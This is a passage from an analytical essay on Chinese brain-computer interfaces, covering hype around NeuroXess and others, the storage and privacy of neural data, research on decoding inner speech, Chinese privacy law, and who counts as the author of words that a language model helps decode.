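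But targets with deadlines encourage officials and companies to favour results that can be counted before the deadline. Sichuan's goals include three registered invasive products by 2027 and 3,000 operations a year by 2030. An official who has to meet them has little reason to ask for a longer trial or to question whether a patient needs surgery. A company that hopes to become one of the country's two or three leaders also benefits from announcing a "first" before its rivals do, and publishing a journal paper beforehand would delay the announcement.

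The NMPA helped issue a plan to promote the industry and must also judge whether each device is safe and effective, which puts it in an awkward position. No direct evidence shows that this has lowered its standards, and it still requires registration trials. The clearer problem is that there appears to be no journal paper on NEO's trial, even though the device has been approved.

Governments could reduce the risk without losing speed by requiring companies that receive public money to publish every patient's results, including those of patients who stopped using the device. This would cost very little, because the companies already collect the data for the NMPA. It would also help state investors distinguish technology that works from technology that is only well publicized. Lü Ming, quoted in 重庆商报, said that many BCI companies were blindly copying Elon Musk's technical route, which may not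 be the right one. Published results would show sooner whether that route works.

Tao Hu himself warned about hype in November 2025, when he compared BCIs to the metaverse, another technology that attracted great excitement before it was ready, and told City News Service that "shortcuts can push the field off track". A year later, he told the Beijing News that the field still had no hit product because the technology had not yet shown a unique advantage. He said companies that merely traded on the name "brain-computer interface" would create a bubble that would burst easily.

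Tao's warning is unusually frank for someone who had raised 700 million yuan less than a month earlier. It also serves NeuroXess's interests, since the company is further ahead in clinical trials than most of the start-ups he might be criticising. City News Service reported that under Tao the company releases results only through clinical data. But NeuroXess gave no accuracy figure or paper to support its claim of 300 characters a minute, so his warning applies to NeuroXess as well.

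## Neural data privacy and the authorship of decoded words

Nexithon Technologies argues in a commentary that investors value NeuroXess partly for its dataset, which comes from patients' brains. Someone who uses a speech implant all day also leaves a record of nearly everything they say, and a language model may have guessed some of those words. Patients therefore need to know who holds their data and whether other people will treat every decoded sentence as the patient's own words.

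### Where the data go

Besides raw brain signals and decoded text, a speech implant's software may log when the patient used the system, which sentences they corrected and how well each electrode was working.

The raw signals take up far more space than the text. An American research system with 256 electrodes, each sampled 30,000 times a second, produces about 55 gigabytes an hour at two bytes a sample. At the 80 characters a minute reported for Li, the Huashan patient with two StairMed implants, an hour of text is about 14 kilobytes, so a company could store every sentence a patient ever produced on a memory stick.

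For now, the decoded text is also easier to misuse than the raw signals. Anyone who obtained Casey Harrell's 183,060 sentences could read them, whereas raw signals are of little use without a decoder trained on the same person. But raw signals can reveal things the person never tried to communicate, such as a seizure, and better decoders may reveal more.

An LLM can run on a computer beside the patient or on a company's servers. A model with 7 billion parameters, the size Yuan and colleagues trained for Mandarin, needs about 14 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on one good graphics card. With a local model, neither signals nor text has to leave the room. A cloud service can offer a larger model, but the patient's system has to send it at least the decoded syllables or candidate sentences. If the model uses the conversation as context, the system also has to send what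 the other person said. Encryption protects the text in transit, but an ordinary cloud model has to process it in readable form.

The LLM in Li's system has tens of billions of parameters, probably too many for her phone to run. Press accounts of the trial do not appear to say whether the model runs on a hospital computer or in a data centre.

Hospitals and companies also share recordings to train better decoders. Huashan has worked with nearly ten Chinese BCI companies, and Xinhua reports that all the partners in its network can train their models on iBrain, a dataset that combines recordings from several hospitals. INSIDE built a large model with the hospital, and Mao Ying, Huashan's president, expects it to help with language decoding, image interpretation, motion analysis and the control of smart devices. It is unclear how many patients' recordings are in iBrain, whether the companies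 receive copies and what the patients agreed to.

NeuroXess is building its own dataset at SimLife, the site where its patients practise everyday tasks. According to Nexithon Technologies, the company says SimLife can train 20 people at once and gather about 18,000 hours of data a year. That is about two and a half hours a day for each place. But NeuroXess appears to have only about six long-term patients, who would each have to spend more than eight hours a day there to reach that total, so the figure is probably a capacity or a target.

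NeuroXess wants to use these data to train models that interpret a person's intention together with their surroundings and the task. To do so, it would have to record where patients were and what they were doing as well as their brain signals, which would make the data more useful but also more intrusive. Neuralink is collecting data on a similar scale. Its 50,000 hours of recordings include 9,000 from one participant, equivalent to more than a year of continuous recording.

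### What the signals reveal about inner speech

The best evidence on whether such recordings could expose private thoughts comes from Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*. They studied four people in an American trial who had penetrating electrodes in the motor cortex. Three had ALS, including a man who could move only his eyes, and the fourth had had a stroke.

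In the simplest test, the participants tried to say, imagined saying, heard or silently read seven short words. Random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. For one woman, the decoder identified 97.9% of the words she tried to say aloud and 72.6% of those she imagined saying. For another, it identified 92.1% of the words she heard and 80.0% of those she tried to say. An implant might therefore also pick up traces of other people's speech, although telling seven words apart is much easier than transcribing a conversation.

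Imagined words produced weaker versions of the neural patterns seen when people tried to say words. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could therefore decode inner speech better than chance. But the researchers found a consistent difference between the two signals, which they call "motor intent", that helps a decoder distinguish attempted speech from inner speech.

Three participants then imagined saying whole sentences shown on a screen while the system decoded them live. With a 50-word vocabulary, it got between 14% and 33% of words wrong. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, which two participants tried, the error rate was between 26% and 54%. The participants cooperated fully and had spent up to an hour imagining sentences to train the decoder. Even so, Kunz told The New York Times (2025) that the system was not yet good enough for conversation.

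The researchers also looked for inner speech they had not asked for. One woman memorised a sequence of three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then moved a joystick in those directions. While she remembered the sequence, decoders detected each direction better than chance, probably because she was repeating the words to herself. With a single arrow, which takes no effort to remember, the decoders did no better than chance. They also failed when she had to remember the movements as a drawing.

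In another test, two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted. The language model in this analysis could output only numbers, but each number it output did not depend on the one before, so it could not have produced the rising order by itself. With an ordinary language model, the system decoded far fewer numbers, about 0.45 per trial for one participant and 2.0 for the other.

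When Kunz and colleagues asked participants to think about something verbal, such as a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced more words than when participants tried to clear their minds. But the sentences were mostly gibberish. The researchers conclude that nobody has yet decoded complete, intelligible sentences from free thought.

No Chinese team has published evidence that its implant can read a patient's memories, opinions or secrets. NEO cannot decode words, and the speech implants, including Li's in silent mode, decode speech that the patient is deliberately trying to produce.

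Kunz and colleagues tested two ways to prevent accidental output. For a system that decodes attempted speech, they trained the decoder to treat imagined sentences as silence. This worked on stored recordings, but they have not tested it live. For a system that decodes inner speech, they had one woman unlock the decoder by imagining a key phrase. In live tests, the system correctly identified whether she had imagined the phrase in 79 of 80 trials (98.75%). Stanford Medicine (2025) suggests choosing a phrase that people would not think of by accident, such as "as above, so below".

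Both methods control what the system outputs, but they don't remove inner speech from the raw recordings. A company that keeps those recordings could later run a different decoder on them. So patients also need limits on what companies store and who can use it.

The researchers have released the neural recordings from their experiments in a public dataset with the same title, so others can check their results. They replaced the participants' names with labels, but this gives little protection when so few people have implants. The paper gives each person's age, diagnosis and date of surgery. The participant labelled T15 is Casey Harrell, who has spoken publicly about his implant. A Chinese patient who has avoided publicity could be almost as easy to identify.

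### What Chinese law requires

China's main privacy statute, the Personal Information Protection Law, took effect in November 2021 and does not name neural data. Article 28 defines sensitive information as information whose leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property, and its examples include biometric and medical information (DigiChina translation, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). In *Neural personal information and its legal protection*, Wei, Cheng and Feng (2025) conclude that brain data meet this definition. This reading is natural for implants because their recordings come from medical treatment or research.

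If so, the main articles would apply as the table shows. "Separate consent" means the person agrees to that particular use, not just to a general form.

| Article | Rule | Effect on an implant |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Collect only what the purpose requires | A company needs a reason to keep raw signals if a summary is enough for decoding |
| 14 | Obtain new consent if the purpose changes | Consent to restoring speech does not cover training a model to interpret images |
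| 15 | People can withdraw consent, but earlier use remains valid | The company may not have to retrain a model that has already learned from the recordings |
| 16 | Do not refuse a service because someone declines unnecessary data use | A company cannot withhold decoding from a patient merely for refusing to join a shared dataset |
| 21 | Contractors must follow an agreement on how they use data | A cloud provider cannot train its own model on decoded text unless the agreement allows it |
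| 22 | Tell people who receives their data after a merger or bankruptcy | Patients must learn who has taken over their recordings |
| 23 | Name the recipient and obtain separate consent before sharing | A hospital cannot pass identifiable recordings to unnamed companies |
| 28–30 | Handle sensitive data only for a specific need, with strict protection and separate consent | The company must also explain how the use could affect the patient |
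| 38–39 | Meet extra conditions and obtain separate consent before sending data abroad | These rules apply if the LLM runs on a foreign server |
| 45 | Let people see and copy their data, and in some cases transfer them | A patient might be able to take recordings to another decoder company |

Article 23 matters most for iBrain. If Huashan gives identifiable recordings to its partners, patients should know which companies receive them and agree to the sharing. The law does not cover anonymised data, but data count as anonymised only if nobody can restore the person's identity. Wei and colleagues warn that researchers can sometimes identify people from brain data even after standard anonymisation, so deleting names may not be enough.

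The official guidance also does not mention neural data. China's 2024 guide to sensitive information lists voiceprints as an example of biometric data, according to Mayer Brown (2024), so the copy of Li's old voice may have clearer protection than her brain signals. A newer national standard took effect on 1 November 2025. DLA Piper's *China definition and handling of sensitive personal information helpfully clarified* (2025) describes it as narrowing the definition. The categories in Morgan Lewis' *China's New Standard on Sensitive Personal Information Goes into Effect November 1* (2025) do not include neural data as such, but they do include medical information and a general category for other high-risk data. CGTN (2026) reports that the market regulator released more standards in April 2026, some of them for BCIs. However, a technical standard cannot change the status of neural data in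 the statute.

The Data Security Law, also from 2021, covers all kinds of data but does not name neural data either. It creates a system for grading data by the harm that misuse could cause, and organisations that handle "important data" must carry out regular risk assessments. China's rules on human genetic resources cover genetic material and the genetic data derived from it, so they would not normally apply to a brain recording.

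*Ethics Guidelines for Brain-Computer Interface Research* (2024), a non-binding document translated by CSET, mentions neural data by name. Section 4.4 classes the data as private because they reflect a person's mental state, health, personality and even wealth. The guidelines say an ethics committee should approve what researchers collect and who can see it. Section 4.3 requires written consent and lets participants withdraw at any stage without conditions. The guidelines cover research, so they offer less protection to someone who buys an implant after it is approved.

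*Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) describes two later sets of ethics guidelines, one from July 2025 on neurotechnology research and one from January 2026 on reviewing BCI trials. The seven ministries' industry plan of August 2025 also calls for "preventing brain privacy leakage". This shows official concern, but an industry plan gives patients no enforceable right.

Zhao and Lin mainly object that none of these documents deals with consent that changes after surgery. They cite a woman known as Patient R, who said she lost "a part of me" when she had to give up an implant that predicted her seizures. They propose asking patients for consent again at set points, including when patients can control the device reliably and before a trial ends. They also say patients should be able to leave a study without automatically losing the implant.

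The same appointments could cover data. Before surgery, few people can picture what years of recording will involve. Afterwards, someone who can speak only through an implant can't easily refuse the company's new terms, even if Article 16 protects their right to do so.

### Access by the state

The Personal Information Protection Law also binds government bodies. Under Articles 33 to 35, they may handle only the information their legal duties require, and they must notify the person unless secrecy rules apply or notice would obstruct those duties. They do not need consent to handle information necessary for a statutory duty. Article 35 of the Data Security Law requires organisations and individuals to cooperate when police or state security bodies lawfully request data for a criminal investigation or national security. The request must go through "strict" approval procedures, but the article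 does not require a court's permission. Neither law makes an exception for brain recordings or decoded speech.

Wei and colleagues criticise this weak oversight, but their proposal could make the imbalance worse. They would ban the general collection of "highly identifiable" brain data, which includes signals from the cortex. The government could approve exceptions for national security, major public interests and emergency medical care. Taken literally, this would give state security an exception but leave ordinary speech implants without a clear one.

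Qin and Liu (2025), one of whom works at a local prosecutor's office, argue in a Chinese journal that BCIs could be useful in intelligence work. They also propose safeguards, including respect for self-determination and closer supervision of intelligence bodies. Their article shows that Chinese legal writers are considering such uses, but not that any agency has used data from an implant. There appears to be no public case of a Chinese authority requesting such data.

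### Foreign rules and the wider dispute

UNESCO adopted a broad but non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. *Cognitive frontiers* explains that the 2024 draft covered both neural data and "cognitive biometric data", meaning inferences about mental states from other devices and sensors. A company that infers a patient's attention from an eye tracker could therefore raise the same concerns as one that reads it from an implant.

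Colorado and California went further in 2024 by naming neural data as sensitive in their privacy laws. But both laws largely exempt medical information that health privacy rules already cover, so they matter more for consumer headsets than for hospital implants. For an implant patient, China's broad category of sensitive information may offer as much protection on paper, even though it doesn't name neural data.

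Wang (2026), in *The legal theoretical foundation and regulatory framework for neurodata protection*, identifies three approaches: applying existing law, amending it or creating new rights. Wang favours regional reforms that lead to an international convention. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste (2025), in *Mental privacy*, argue that neurotechnology is eroding the boundary between mental activity and data, and call for precaution and more control for users.

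Zheng and Xia, who interviewed people about BCIs for a Chinese science policy institute, associate treatment devices mainly with safety, effectiveness and informed consent. They place brain privacy and control over decisions among the concerns about BCIs used as services. An implant that connects a patient to a commercial LLM raises both sets of concerns.

Researchers can point to two technical safeguards for inner speech, which Stanford Medicine calls "extremely effective" and Kunz and colleagues describe more cautiously as initial explorations. Chinese officials can cite the ethics guidelines and the industry plan. Huashan and NeuroXess emphasise how large datasets could improve decoding, but neither appears to have published how long it keeps patients' recordings, which companies can use them or how a patient can have them deleted.

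### Whose words are they?

When an LLM picks the right character for a syllable that Li tried to say, the word is still hers, but if the model finishes her sentence, the ending is only a suggestion until she accepts it. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* similarly distinguishes between exact transcription, choosing among candidates, and reconstructing a meaning. The listener usually can't tell which of these has happened, especially when the system reads the text aloud in a copy of the patient's voice. He et al. call this a problem of attributing "who said what".

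The problem is most serious when someone acts on the words. Suppose a doctor asks a woman with ALS whether she agrees to a tracheostomy and a ventilator. She tries to say *wo bu tongyi*, "I don't agree". For the second syllable, the neural decoder assigns invented probabilities of 0.6 to *bu* and 0.3 to *dou*, which would make the sentence "I agree to all of it". Based on the doctor's explanation, the LLM assigns agreement ten times the probability of refusal, a figure that is also invented. Multiplying the probabilities makes agreement five times as likely as refusal, so the synthetic voice says that she agrees.

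The doctor should not treat this as consent. The woman's brain signals favoured refusal by two to one, but the model's estimate of what a patient would say outweighed them. China's Civil Code requires doctors to obtain a patient's explicit consent to surgery, and a prediction that she would probably agree does not meet that requirement.

Showing the system's confidence would help only if the screen showed the decoder's confidence separately from the language model's. The combined probability of agreement is 83%, which looks reassuring, but the probability of refusal from the decoder alone is 67%. A doctor who saw both figures would know to ask again.

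The system could also offer both sentences and let the woman choose, provided she can still select one with her eyes or the implant. This works only if the sentence she wanted is one of the two. The system should also show her the text and wait for her approval before speaking, because her family may find it hard to disregard agreement they have heard in her voice.

For a decision this important, the doctor should ask both "Do you agree?" and "Do you want to refuse?" If her yes-or-no signal is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, both answers will be wrong only 0.25% of the time. They will contradict each other 9.5% of the time, and the doctor can then repeat the questions. The language model should be off for these answers, or give "yes" and "no" equal weight, because how often other patients agree has no bearing on what this woman wants.

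If anyone later disputes her decision, the final text will show only "I agree to all of it". To settle the dispute, the hospital would need the decoder's original probabilities, the candidate sentences and any changes the LLM made. But keeping these records conflicts with privacy, because Article 19 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires the shortest retention period that the purpose allows. The rejected candidates also include things the patient never meant to say, which someone could mistake for her hidden opinions. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the records for medical and legal decisions and delete them for ordinary conversation. Neither purpose normally requires storing the raw brain signals indefinitely.

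Patients won't want to confirm every casual remark. At 80 characters a minute, a ten-character sentence takes 7.5 seconds, so a two-second confirmation would make it take about 27% longer. Patients could use a fast mode for conversation and switch to a stricter one for decisions about money or medical treatment.

It is less clear who is responsible when a wrong sentence causes harm. The 2024 ethics guidelines call for ways to correct common mistakes and for a clear division of responsibility between providers, researchers and participants, but they do not specify who is responsible for what. The doctor should be responsible for checking consent, and the company for faults in its software and for warning users about its limits. Nobody should hold patients to a sentence they had no chance to reject.

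Article 8 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires organisations to avoid harming people through inaccurate information about them. A wrongly decoded sentence in a medical record could count as such information, and Article 46 lets the patient ask for a correction. But a patient who can communicate only through the implant would have to ask through the same system that got the sentence wrong.
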